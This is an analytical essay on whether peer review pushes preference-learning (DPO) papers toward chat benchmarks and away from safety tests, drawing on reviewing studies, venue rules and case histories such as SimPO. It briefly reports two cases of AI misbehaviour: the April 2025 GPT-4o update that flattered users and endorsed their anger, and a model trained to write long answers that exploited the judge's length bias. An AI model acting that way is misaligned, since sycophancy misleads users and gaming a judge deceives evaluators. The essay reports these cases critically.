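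The closest figures are for comments on the state of the art and on comparisons with earlier work. Fewer than one review in five comments on whether the method beats the best existing one. We would expect more of these comments if reviewers mainly wanted authors to top a leaderboard. More than half of reviews discuss comparisons with earlier work, which is a reasonable concern in a field with dozens of DPO variants.

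But a request for a comparison could lead authors to use a chat benchmark even if the reviewer doesn't name one. If a reviewer asks for SimPO as a baseline, for example, the authors need a test on which SimPO already has a score, or at least one for which its developers published their settings. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are the obvious choices. Reviewers might therefore be reinforcing the use of chat benchmarks while asking only for a fair comparison. This is plausible, given how many papers copied SimPO's set-up, but none of these studies tests it.

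Reviewers also sometimes question benchmarks. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) sorted the weaknesses raised in human and AI reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 papers into 14 themes. One theme, apparently among the most frequent, was doubt about the reliability and validity of benchmarks, datasets and metrics. A reviewer with such doubts might say that a preference-learning paper should rely less on win rates.

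Reviewers in Deng and colleagues' sample commented on comparisons about eight times as often as on statistics. This is probably the wrong balance for chat benchmarks, because so many reported leads are small enough to be due to chance. A confidence interval on AlpacaEval 2 would often be more informative than a score on one more benchmark.

### Do they ask for safety evaluations?

The categories barely cover safety. Kargaran and colleagues have a category for broader impact and ethics, and one of its subcategories covers papers that ignore "potential biases, fairness, or safety issues". The category isn't among the 11 strongest predictors of a reviewer's score. Li, Ma and colleagues have no category for safety, so a comment about it would go under something like experiments, significance or "other".

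In Deng and colleagues' table, 5.6% of reviews comment on ethics, a subcategory that includes bias, harm to vulnerable groups and misuse. These comments have one of the weakest links with the overall score.

The 5.6% figure could overstate or understate how often reviewers ask for safety evaluations. Some of those reviewers probably wanted a paragraph about risks and no new test. Other reviewers may have asked for a safety test that the researchers counted in another category. Deng and colleagues define experimental design to include the choice of datasets and metrics, so a request to run XSTest would probably go there.

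The 5.6% is also an average over every subject at two large conferences. Reviewers of a paper on reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs have no reason to ask for jailbreak attacks. Reviewers of preference-learning papers might raise safety much more often. One of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's 14 themes is incomplete security evaluation and weak robustness to realistic attacks, so at least some reviewers, human or AI, do ask for such tests where the subject calls for them.

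Someone could count reviewers' requests for tests directly by searching all of ICLR's public reviews of preference-learning papers for the names of chat benchmarks, capability benchmarks and safety tests. People would then have to read the matches to separate requests for a test from comments on results already in the paper.

Even that count would need careful interpretation, because reviewers don't ask for AlpacaEval 2 if the paper already includes it. The fairest comparison would take the papers without a chat benchmark and find the share whose reviewers ask for one, then do the same for papers without a safety evaluation.

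### How much is half a point worth?

Requests from reviewers matter to authors mainly because of the scores that come with them. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analysed 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. The table shows how the acceptance rate rose with the average reviewer score:

| Average score (within 0.125) | Papers accepted (%) |
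|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 4.5 | 15.4 |
| 5.0 | 29.6 |
| 5.5 | 48.0 |
| 6.0 | 73.5 |

On ICLR's 2026 scale, a 4 means slightly below the bar for acceptance and a 6 means slightly above it, with no score in between. If four reviewers give a paper 4, 4, 6 and 6, its average is 5.0, and one reviewer moving from 4 to 6 raises it to 5.5. ICLR accepted 48.0% of papers with averages near 5.5 and 29.6% of those near 5.0.

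The 18-point difference is an association and shouldn't be read as the effect of satisfying one reviewer in a rebuttal, the authors' reply to the reviews. Papers that average 5.5 are probably better than papers that average 5.0, and area chairs read the reviews rather than just adding up the scores. Still, the example explains why an author with a borderline paper would spend a week running a test that one reviewer wanted.

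The rates also combine six years in which the scoring scale and the standard for acceptance changed. Xu and colleagues estimated that the score at which a paper has an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points between 2024 and 2026 in the 14 research areas with enough data. A paper that scored 5.0 in 2026 therefore probably had a better chance of acceptance than the rate in the table.

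Acceptance also depends on the subject. Among papers scoring near 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. Some of that spread must be chance, because these are the extremes of a large number of topics. In 2026, the typical gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues give no figures for preference learning or AI safety as topics. Their closest topic is "LLM-as-judge", which covers papers whose title or abstract matches that subject. ICLR accepted 41.7% of these papers in 2025 and 29.1% in 2026, compared with 32.2% and 28.5% overall. Submissions on the topic rose from 72 to 230 between those years, so the advantage may have disappeared as the subject became crowded. Papers labelled as covering societal questions and fairness had one of the three lowest acceptance rates in 2024,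 the only year ICLR used that label. Xu and colleagues warn that unclear definitions may explain part of this result. We can't tell from either topic's results whether a preference-learning paper does better with a safety test or without one.

### Does it pay to add what reviewers want?

Kargaran and colleagues come closer to answering this because they saved the scores reviewers gave before authors replied. At ICLR 2025, 23% of reviewers' scores went up after the replies, 75% stayed the same and about 1% went down. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crossed the acceptance threshold on that year's scale.

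Small changes were enough to reorder the papers. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of submissions, and nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the replies had dropped out of it afterwards.

ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average score rose, but only 7.8% of those whose average stayed the same. Again, much of this gap is unrelated to the replies. The papers whose scores rose had started higher, at 5.21 on average against 4.30. Their authors were also more likely to have replied, perhaps because authors with very low scores often give up.

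Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o label the strategies in authors' replies to see which ones were associated with score increases. The best predictors were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores, which authors can't control at that stage. Replies backed by evidence were also associated with increases, and vague defences with unchanged scores. The evidence could be a new experiment, a citation, a technical explanation or a pointer to a table already in the paper. New experiments also had their own label, which isn't among the 15 strongest predictors.

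New experiments may still help, since the broader label for evidence may have absorbed their effect. Reviewers may also ask for experiments most often when they already dislike a paper. A better comparison would use papers with similar first scores and the same request, where some authors ran the experiment and others explained why they hadn't. Nobody seems to have done this for chat benchmarks.

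### AI-written reviews

Language models write a growing share of reviews, which could change what authors have to prepare for. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection tool classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. If those reviews were spread randomly across papers, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one.

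Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, choosing papers that had one human review and one AI-generated review. This is a good design because the human and the model judged the same work. The AI-generated reviews had scores about a point higher on average. They focused less on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. The detector used to classify the reviews makes some mistakes, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

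Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez instead had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers from ICLR 2026, 100 each from the talks, posters and rejections. They removed any sign of the decision from the papers and gave each model the same instructions. All three models scored the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones. The models listed missing or weak comparisons with baselines as a weakness more often than the human reviewers did, while the humans criticized computing costs more often.

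The models had been told that a valuable paper doesn't necessarily need state-of-the-art results. Their requests for more baselines don't contradict this instruction, but they suggest that a general statement in a reviewer guide may do little to reduce such requests. The two studies' findings don't fully agree, since one found AI reviews more concerned with scalability and the other found them less concerned with computing costs. The studies used different categories, and their prompts may have differed too, because Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews that real reviewers had obtained however they liked.

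Models also tend to raise more points than people do. Li, Ma and colleagues compared the weaknesses that models listed with those in human reviews of the same paper. Only 19% of GPT-5.2's points and 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched a point that any of the humans had made. The unmatched points aren't necessarily wrong, since human reviewers leave out a lot. But an author who receives such a review has more requests to answer, including some for tests that no human reviewer thought necessary.

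If the pattern in baselines holds for preference-learning papers, AI reviews would increase the demand for comparisons with other methods. But AI reviews also give higher scores, and a reviewer who asks for five more baselines and still recommends acceptance puts little pressure on the authors to add them. The effect on borderline papers could go in either direction.

AI reviewers may not make up for a shortage of safety requests. Deng and colleagues found that models usually cover more subjects than a single human reviewer. GPT-5.2 covered 84% as many subcategories as all of a paper's human reviewers combined, compared with 56% for one person. But relative to human comments, the models' comments were weakest on policy, the group of subjects that includes ethics and misuse. There they were less thorough and agreed less often with the human reviewers. A conference that wanted more safety evaluation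 would probably have to ask its AI reviewers for it explicitly.

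## What do reviewing rules and surveys say about benchmark demands?

ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and ACL Rolling Review don't require authors to report any particular benchmark. They ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, and all but ICML also warn against rejecting a paper just because another method scores higher. A reviewer who rejected a preference-learning paper only because it lacked an AlpacaEval 2 score would have little support in the written rules. The rules do allow reviewers to ask for the score when a paper claims to beat earlier methods. Authors' complaints also suggest that some reviewers ignore the rules.

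### State-of-the-art results and extra experiments

A result is state of the art, or SOTA, if no earlier method has done better on the same test. The 2026 conference guidelines and ACL Rolling Review's current ones treat SOTA results, extra experiments and harm as follows:

| Venue | Results below the state of the art | Requests for experiments | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | "does not by itself constitute grounds for rejection" | Allowed, if they mainly check results already in the paper | Reviewers report possible breaches of the Code of Ethics |
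| NeurIPS | Area chairs should accept that new approaches can't compete at first | Reviewers should explain what question the experiment would answer | Reviewers check the discussion of limitations and can ask for an ethics review |
| ICML | No rule in the main-track form | Questions only where the answer would probably change the evaluation | Much the same as NeurIPS |
| ACL Rolling Review | Acceptable, unless the authors claim SOTA results | Suggestions only, unless the paper's claim depends on them | Reviewers can ask for an ethics review |

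Whether a benchmark demand is fair depends a lot on what the paper claims. Papers on DPO variants often claim higher win rates than earlier methods, and a reviewer can fairly ask them to show this against strong baselines on a common test. A reviewer would have less reason to ask this of a paper that claimed only to make training cheaper or more stable.

At NeurIPS, the area chair can also overrule a reviewer's request. In its advice on the first meta-review, NeurIPS distinguishes a missing "critical baseline" from "unreasonable requests for additional experiments", and the area chair decides whether Arena-Hard counts as critical.

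ICLR and NeurIPS have different rules about preprints, which matters because a new DPO variant usually appears online long before a conference accepts it. ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their method with papers that exist only as preprints. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike, and exempts only work that appeared after March 1, 2026. A NeurIPS reviewer can therefore expect comparisons with many more variants.

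NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors to label each paper with a contribution type. Reviewers are not allowed to penalise a theory paper for having no experiments, for example. Most preference-learning papers would probably count as "general", the default type, which doesn't have that exemption.

### ACL Rolling Review's list of heuristics

ACL Rolling Review has the most detailed rules, including the list of reviewing heuristics that Purkayastha and colleagues drew on. According to Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023), in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, the list started with eight items at the EMNLP conference in 2020 and had grown to 14 by 2023. By May 2026 it had 17. These five matter most for benchmarks:

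- **H5: the results "do not surpass the latest SOTA".** ACL Rolling Review answers that SOTA results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", since a method could instead be more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret.
- **H13: the authors could also run some extra experiment.** This is true of every paper. A reviewer who thinks the paper's claim depends on the experiment has to explain why.
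- **H14: the authors should compare with a closed model.** Outsiders know little about how companies trained such models, or whether the training data included the test questions.
- **H15: the authors should have done something else.** This is a weakness only if the authors' choice stops them from answering their question, their framing is misleading, or the question isn't worth asking.
- **H16: the authors admit a limitation.** Reviewers shouldn't simply copy it into their list of weaknesses.

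A request for AlpacaEval 2 could fall under H14 as well as H13, because the benchmark relies on GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model.

ACL Rolling Review also lists problems that reviewers should look for in papers, and several apply to chat benchmarks. Authors should have evidence that any LLM judges they use are reliable for that purpose, explain their choice of benchmarks, report statistical significance for their main results, and avoid relying on a bad precedent. Jang and colleagues chose AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard because earlier papers had used them, and a reviewer could reasonably question that choice. A reviewer who followed all this advice would be more likely to ask whether GPT-4 can tell two similar models apart than to ask for another leaderboard.

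ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to name the methods they have in mind instead of writing that recent baselines are missing. That is much more useful to authors, but a list of named DPO variants may also steer them towards whichever tests those variants share.

### Do the rules on harm call for safety tests?

The rules on harm mostly concern what authors discuss, not what they measure. ICLR reviewers fill in a short form on whether a paper may violate the conference's Code of Ethics and, if so, why. ICML asks whether authors have adequately discussed limitations and possible negative effects on society, and wants reviewers to reward openness about them. NeurIPS asks a similar question, and its options for an ethics review include "Safety and security" and "Deception and harassment". It also lists failure to discuss a method's dual-use implications (its potential for both harmful and beneficial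 use) as an example of a clear ethics concern. NeurIPS ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it, although program chairs can in extreme cases.

A preference-learning paper could meet these requirements without any safety tests. Tunstall's and Meng's groups both acknowledged leaving safety aside, and the conferences want to encourage this kind of openness.

The heuristics that discourage reviewers from requesting unnecessary leaderboard results also apply to unnecessary safety tests. If a paper claims only to improve helpfulness, a request for XSTest is an extra experiment under H13, and the authors' admission that they didn't test safety is a limitation under H16. The reviewer has a stronger case if the paper claims to improve alignment in general but tests only helpfulness, because ACL Rolling Review also warns against claims broader than the evidence. Even then, the authors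 could satisfy the reviewer by narrowing the claim instead of running the test.

### Reporting a bad review

Since October 2024, authors at ACL Rolling Review have been able to report problems with a review by choosing from a list of codes, now numbered I1 to I12. Code I2 covers the heuristics in general, and I10 covers requests for extra experiments or comparisons with closed models. The area chair decides whether the report has merit and takes it into account in the meta-review.

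Area chairs are also supposed to catch such problems earlier. ACL Rolling Review tells them to check incoming reviews for heuristics such as "results are not sota" and to ask the reviewer to fix them. Since May 2025, conference chairs and ACL Rolling Review's editors have been able to bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting their own papers in the next cycle. The examples are extremely short, unprofessional or AI-generated reviews, so a polite but unnecessary request for Arena-Hard probably wouldn't qualify.

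Reviewers can also check their drafts with REVAS, a tool built at the Technical University of Darmstadt and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), a reviewer pastes in the "weaknesses" section of a draft and receives feedback, which the reviewer can ignore. REVAS has no role in scores or decisions. In March 2026 it checked only for general qualities, such as whether a comment was specific and whether authors could act on it. From May it also checked for 10 of the 17 heuristics, including all five listed above.

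REVAS checks the text of the review but not the paper. It can detect a sentence that asks for an extra experiment, but it can't determine whether the paper's main claim depends on that experiment, which is what H13 is about. For the same reason, it might flag a well-founded request for a jailbreak test if the reviewer didn't justify it, though having to justify it would probably improve the review.

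There is little evidence so far that REVAS helps. In the March trial, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and reviewers then edited their text. The reviews improved by REVAS's own measure, but this is a weak test because reviewers were editing in response to its feedback. ACL Rolling Review plans to check whether authors report fewer problems, which would be much better evidence.

### Did reviewers follow the rules at ACL 2023?

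The rules can be compared with what reviewers did at the 2023 ACL conference. Rogers and colleagues, who chaired it, asked all 4,490 reviewers, including experienced ones, to read a tutorial containing the 14 heuristics. Authors could then flag problems with the reviews they received, choosing from a fixed list of issue types. ACL added an explanation of these types to the tutorial after authors had started replying to reviews.

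The problems authors reported most often were reviewer heuristics such as "too simple" and "not SOTA", according to ACL's summary of the results. Some reviewers evidently kept using these heuristics after the chairs asked them not to, or at least many authors thought so.

We can't infer from these reports what share of all reviews contained a heuristic, because the ranking covers only what unhappy authors objected to. Authors complained most about reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject, and an author who had received a high score had little reason to report a lazy comment. The category also combines several heuristics, so demands for SOTA results may have been only a small part of it. The reviews predate DPO and the chat benchmarks now used to test its variants.

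The chairs' survey after the conference suggests that written rules have a limited effect partly because some reviewers won't make time for training. Most of the 510 reviewers who answered, 11.4% of the total, found the training materials clear, but 13.4% of respondents said they would probably never make time for reviewer training in any format. The true share could be higher, because people who answer surveys about reviewing are probably more conscientious than average.

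### What do researchers think about benchmarks?

Many researchers may care less about benchmarks than their colleagues assume. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with statements including "Currently, the field focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks." Respondents could choose one of four levels of agreement, with no neutral option, or decline to answer. They also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points.

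Michael and colleagues compared the guesses with the answers and found that researchers greatly overestimated how much the community believed in the usefulness of benchmarks. This could help explain why authors run tests that nobody has asked for. An author who expects reviewers to care about benchmark scores will include them, and other authors who read the paper will take the scores as further evidence that reviewers care. The practice could continue even if most reviewers privately thought it excessive.

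The survey doesn't show that this happens, because Michael and colleagues didn't ask what people demand in reviews. Someone can think the field is too focused on benchmarks and still, as a reviewer, ask for a popular one because it's the quickest way to judge an unfamiliar method. To illustrate why false beliefs about colleagues matter, Michael and colleagues described an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic for fear of reviewers, but they didn't measure how often this occurs.

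The sample was also small and somewhat unrepresentative. Of the 480 people who completed the survey in May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for ACL venues, about 5% of all such authors. They recruited through a mailing list, a conference, social media and personal invitations. About 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of ACL's members, and 3% were from China, compared with 9% of members.

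The statements about research programmes covered scale, benchmarks, model architectures, text generation and interpretability, but not preference learning or safety evaluation. In response to statements about AI risk, a narrow majority agreed that artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and a substantial minority thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. These answers show that many potential reviewers took AI risk seriously in 2022, but not whether they would ask for tests of it in a paper on a new training method.

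A different survey, by Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers in 2022, examined how well conferences match reviewers to papers. Rogers and colleagues report that 54% of reviewers said they had been given papers in the right area but on subjects that didn't interest them. The chairs suspect that this leads to lukewarm reviews that identify no serious problem. An author who responds to such a review by running another benchmark may be wasting effort, because the missing benchmark wasn't the reason the review was lukewarm.

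### The Benchmark Lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the AI labs Google Brain and DeepMind, makes the best-developed argument that reviewers help determine which benchmarks a field uses. It argues that a method's success depends partly on luck, because the method has to suit the benchmarks the research community happens to have chosen.

In their account, a benchmark becomes popular, perhaps because an influential paper used it. Reviewers start to criticise papers that leave it out, sometimes without considering whether it suits the method. Authors learn to include it as a safe choice, which makes later reviewers more likely to expect it. Researchers also accumulate tricks for scoring well, which puts new approaches at a disadvantage against older methods tuned over years. By then the benchmark is hard to replace, even if it has known faults.

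Dehghani and colleagues have good evidence that a benchmark's choice of tasks can change which model researchers conclude is best. They used the scores of more than 50 language models on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks from eight, and these produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 choices gave different rankings of the top three models.

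Dehghani and colleagues have weaker evidence about reviewers. They checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pre-trained language models, and found that every one reported results on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. This shows that GLUE had become standard among influential papers, but not that reviewers caused this. Researchers might have chosen it because it was convenient or to compare their models with earlier ones. Dehghani and colleagues say every researcher eventually encounters requests for missing datasets, but they didn't count such requests in reviews. The same problem applies to preference learning, where UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2 could have spread only because researchers copied one another.

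They offer reviewers and area chairs a nine-item checklist. The first item asks whether a reviewer who is unhappy with the choice of benchmarks has any reason beyond the belief that certain ones are "must-have". Others ask:

- whether the reviewers have considered benefits such as efficiency, fairness and simplicity;
- whether they have looked at variation between training runs, and at statistical significance;
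- whether the authors could afford the experiments requested;
- whether the reviewers have valued a new idea that departs from current fashion.

For a typical DPO variant with a small lead, the checklist's item on variation may be the most useful. The checklist would discourage a reviewer from demanding Arena-Hard out of habit, but it has no item on safety, so it wouldn't prompt anyone to ask how the trained model responds to a harmful request.

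### Why reviewers might be right to ask

Shared tests make it harder for authors to report only the results that favour their method. Dehghani and colleagues recognise this, and call what happens without such tests "rigging the lottery". Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, had no agreed way to divide up the data or score the results, and the ranking of methods could change with the metric. Researchers training agents to play Atari games did share a benchmark, but some used 49 games and others 57, and they disagreed about whether an episode ended when the player lost one life or when the game was over. In such conditions a field can appear to make progress while authors are just finding set-ups that suit their methods.

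Strong baselines matter for similar reasons. Dehghani and colleagues cite a 2009 study of information retrieval, the field behind search engines, that attributed a decade of stagnation to comparisons with weak baselines. A reviewer who asks for a well-tuned DPO baseline is trying to prevent similar stagnation. Meng and colleagues' tuned comparison suggests that preference learning faces this risk too.

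Heavy use doesn't always ruin a benchmark. Researchers had tuned image-recognition models on ImageNet for years, but the models' ranking stayed consistent when another group tested them on a different split of the data. This is less reassuring for AlpacaEval 2, because a model can raise its score there by appealing to the judge's preferences, whereas ImageNet has a fixed label for each picture.

Some preference-learning papers use only part of AlpacaEval or replace its usual judge, which creates some of the problems that Dehghani and colleagues found in Atari research. A reviewer who asks for the full set and the standard judge makes the results easier to compare and removes an opportunity to pick a favourable version. Under ACL Rolling Review's rules, that request would be legitimate if the paper's claim depended on the comparison.

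Comparability is just as useful for safety, so none of this is an argument for chat benchmarks in particular. Because the groups led by Li and Yin, Gorbatovski, and Qu each measured safety differently, readers can't tell which of their methods produces the safest model.

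## Is peer review the cause, or do other pressures explain the pattern?

Peer review is probably not the main reason preference-learning papers rely on chat benchmarks. Some authors ran these tests before any reviewer saw their work, and companies with no reviewers have pursued scores on similar benchmarks. Reviewers may still reinforce the habit, since authors can often guess what they will expect.

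The most direct way to look for reviewers' influence is to compare a paper before and after review. Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a public archive that keeps every version. If reviewers cause the pattern, papers first posted without a chat benchmark should often have one in a later version.

### SimPO before and after review

Meng and colleagues posted the first version of their SimPO paper on May 23, 2024, a day after the NeurIPS submission deadline. It already reported AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They posted a second version on July 8 and a third on November 1, after NeurIPS had accepted the paper. The final version gives dates for several additions:

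| Date | Addition | Reason given in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 | All the methods retrained on Llama-3-8B Instruct, with a stronger reward model choosing the training pairs | None |
| July 7 | DPO with SimPO's length normalisation or its margin | Questions from other researchers |
| September 16 | Tests of knowledge and mathematics at several learning rates | Complaints about the released models |
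| September 16 | Gemma 2 models, with chat and capability tests | To try SimPO on a strong open model |
| September 16 | A Chatbot Arena ranking | To check the automated scores against real users' votes |
| November 1 | More discussion of length normalisation and of drift from the original model | None |

NeurIPS released its reviews at the end of July, so reviewers can't have prompted the July additions. One of those additions tested whether SimPO's two changes to the loss would also help DPO, a question a reviewer might well have asked. Meng and colleagues found that the changes didn't help consistently. Length normalisation raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-7B Base, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-7B Instruct.

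The other July experiment made SimPO's contribution look smaller. With pairs chosen by the stronger reward model, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B Instruct rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and DPO's rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. Better pairs therefore added 7.9 to 9 points, while using SimPO instead of DPO added 4.4 to 5.5. Without length control, the two methods tied at 47.5%. The authors reported this result before they received any reviews.

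The September additions followed "extensive feedback" about worse performance on tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. To investigate, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B Instruct at three learning rates, which control how far each update moves the model's parameters.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
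| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.000001 (the released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

These scores come from a different testing set-up than the GSM8K results in the paper's main comparison of methods, so they can be compared only with one another. Doubling the learning rate from 0.0000005 to 0.000001 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points but lowered GSM8K by 19.6 and MMLU by 7.4. Someone who wanted a good all-round model would probably have chosen the lower rate. Meng and colleagues released the model with the highest chat score, which suggests that they gave that score the most weight. They had reported its chat score of 53.7% by early July, so the reviews can't have prompted this choice either.

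People who tried the model noticed the damage, and the authors then published figures showing it. For Gemma 2, they also reported GSM8K and MMLU alongside the chat scores. SimPO did no such harm there, with GSM8K going from 87.4% to 88.0% and MMLU from 72.7% to 72.2%. Public release worked as a kind of review. But the complaints described in the paper were about knowledge and mathematics, and the final version still has no test of harmful behaviour.

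The November changes are harder to explain. SimPO has no penalty for drifting from the original model, but according to the new text, a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models keep the drift small in practice. A reviewer may have asked for that argument, but the paper's versions don't show why the text changed.

### SOS-Bench before and after review

Feuer and colleagues posted two versions of their SOS-Bench study, which criticises LLM judges, on September 23 and 30, 2024. They posted a third on January 27, 2025, after ICLR had accepted the paper. The final version uses a panel of four LLM judges to check whether its results depend on the choice of judge. One of the four is a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated October 22, 2024, so the full panel can't have been in either September version or in the paper that ICLR received at the start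 of October.

Feuer and colleagues put the cost of adding the panel at $600 in fees to the companies whose models did the judging, compared with $40 for the original result with one judge. A reviewer could reasonably have asked whether one judge was enough, and the timing fits that explanation, but the authors could also have thought of adding the panel themselves. Either way, the panel made an existing result more reliable and didn't add another leaderboard.

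The final paper also seems to soften a claim. According to the abstract on its arXiv page, the fine-tuning stage, not preference learning, has "the greatest impact on alignment". The abstract in the final paper says only that this stage has "a large impact". Reviewers often object to claims that go further than the evidence, so this may be another effect of review.

Neither paper gained its first chat benchmark after review, but two papers can't show how often that happens. A larger comparison would be fairly easy to run at ICLR by listing the tests in the submitted and final versions of every preference-learning paper, then searching the reviews for requests for each new test. That would be much better evidence than the version histories alone, because it would separate additions reviewers requested from those authors chose to make.

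### Did authors expect the request?

SimPO's first version already included chat benchmarks, so reviewers didn't make Meng and colleagues add them. The team may still have included them because they expected reviewers to want them. They wrote that version for NeurIPS, and experienced authors know what their reviewers are likely to look for.

The trouble is that the first version would look much the same either way. Suppose that authors who are thinking about reviewers have a 95% chance of including AlpacaEval 2, and authors who choose tests purely for their own reasons have an 85% chance. These figures are invented, but they show how little the observation tells us. Someone who started at 50% on whether the authors had reviewers in mind should move only to about 53% after seeing the test in the first version:

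$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.53$$

People who did not expect peer review are a more useful test. If they pursue the same leaderboard scores, other pressures can produce the pattern without peer review.

### Snorkel and the AlpacaEval leaderboard

Snorkel AI helps businesses build AI models from their own data. According to the company's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), its version of Mistral 7B reached second place on the leaderboard in January 2024, behind only GPT-4, the reference model. The Snorkel model led the next competitor by more than seven points and kept its rank for over a month.

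The method was a loop:

1. The model wrote several answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback.
2. A small reward model, PairRM, ranked the answers.
3. DPO trained the model on the best and worst answer to each prompt.
4. The improved model wrote new answers, and the process started again.

Both PairRM and AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers, so the model learned to write them. Snorkel AI then asked AlpacaEval's makers to adjust for length, and they did, although this lowered Snorkel's own score. By April the model was in 12th place, partly because newer models had overtaken it. So outside pressure inflated the score, and Snorkel's public complaint helped to correct it.

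Snorkel doesn't mention a conference in its account of the project, which it describes as a step towards aligning models for business customers. It says it doesn't "just do research for fun". A company blog is partly advertising, so Snorkel's claim to care little about topping a leaderboard deserves some scepticism. But the advertising is also evidence about incentives, because a high rank on AlpacaEval gave a company something to publicise within weeks, without waiting months for a conference decision.

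Snorkel expected to use a different reward model for its customers. It gave the example of a bank or insurer, whose chatbot must never give anything resembling personal financial advice. Commercial pressure can therefore favour caution as well as eagerness to please. But a general leaderboard wouldn't test for that caution, because the test would depend on the customer's rules.

Academic researchers then adopted parts of Snorkel's recipe. For SimPO, Meng and colleagues made the training pairs for their Instruct set-ups in much the same way, also with PairRM, but only once rather than in a loop. They took the sampling temperature for Mistral-7B Instruct, which controls how varied its answers are, from Snorkel's model. Several later papers copied SimPO's set-ups. Part of the standard academic recipe therefore resembles a company's leaderboard entry, and that could happen without a reviewer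 asking for it.

### GPT-4o and the pull of user ratings

Companies also have a direct reason to train models that users like, since users who dislike a chatbot can leave. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery, and it released the update.

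This resembles the problem in academic papers, where a measure of preference goes up and nobody tests for the harm that could accompany it, but no conference reviewer was involved. The incident is weaker evidence about leaderboards, because OpenAI was responding to ratings and trials within its own product. One incident can't show how often commercial pressure has this effect, but it does show that users' approval can lead a company to overrule a warning from testers, even a company with safety staff and many other safety checks.

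### Are chat benchmarks just cheap?

Low cost is a good explanation for using an LLM judge instead of human raters, but judging isn't free. Feuer and colleagues estimate that their experiments on models before and after DPO took about 225 hours on A100 graphics processors and $90 in judging fees. Another experiment, on the size of fine-tuning datasets, took 250 hours and $750 in fees. The fees were higher because they used the original GPT-4 judge to stay consistent with Arena-Hard. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, judging cost more than computing in that experiment.

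They used a cheaper judge, GPT-4o mini, for some of their other results. Even critics of LLM judges have to limit their costs, so cost probably played some part in other groups' choices too.

But cost doesn't explain why authors leave out safety tests. SOS-Bench lists about 450 questions for XSTest and about 310 for StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model should refuse, so both are smaller than AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. Someone still has to score the answers, often with a classifier or another language model, but a group that can pay for AlpacaEval 2 can almost certainly afford XSTest. Running all of SOS-Bench's safety tests would take more work.

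A researcher's time may matter more than fees, because authors would have to run a new safety test on every baseline themselves.

### The recipe and the reasons

Researchers who reuse preference data and training code tend to adopt the evaluations that usually go with them. Meng and colleagues built their experiments on the alignment handbook, a public code collection from Hugging Face, and took the sampling temperature for Mistral-7B Base on AlpacaEval 2 from Zephyr's settings. A group that starts from the same code and data can quickly get comparable chat scores, but would have to do extra work to report anything else.

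*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* is a useful case because D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain their choice of tests. They began by observing that the two answers in a preference pair can differ in many irrelevant ways, which makes it hard for a model to learn why one is better. They had Llama-3-8B Instruct answer a prompt and then had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to the answer. The original became the rejected answer and the revision the preferred one.

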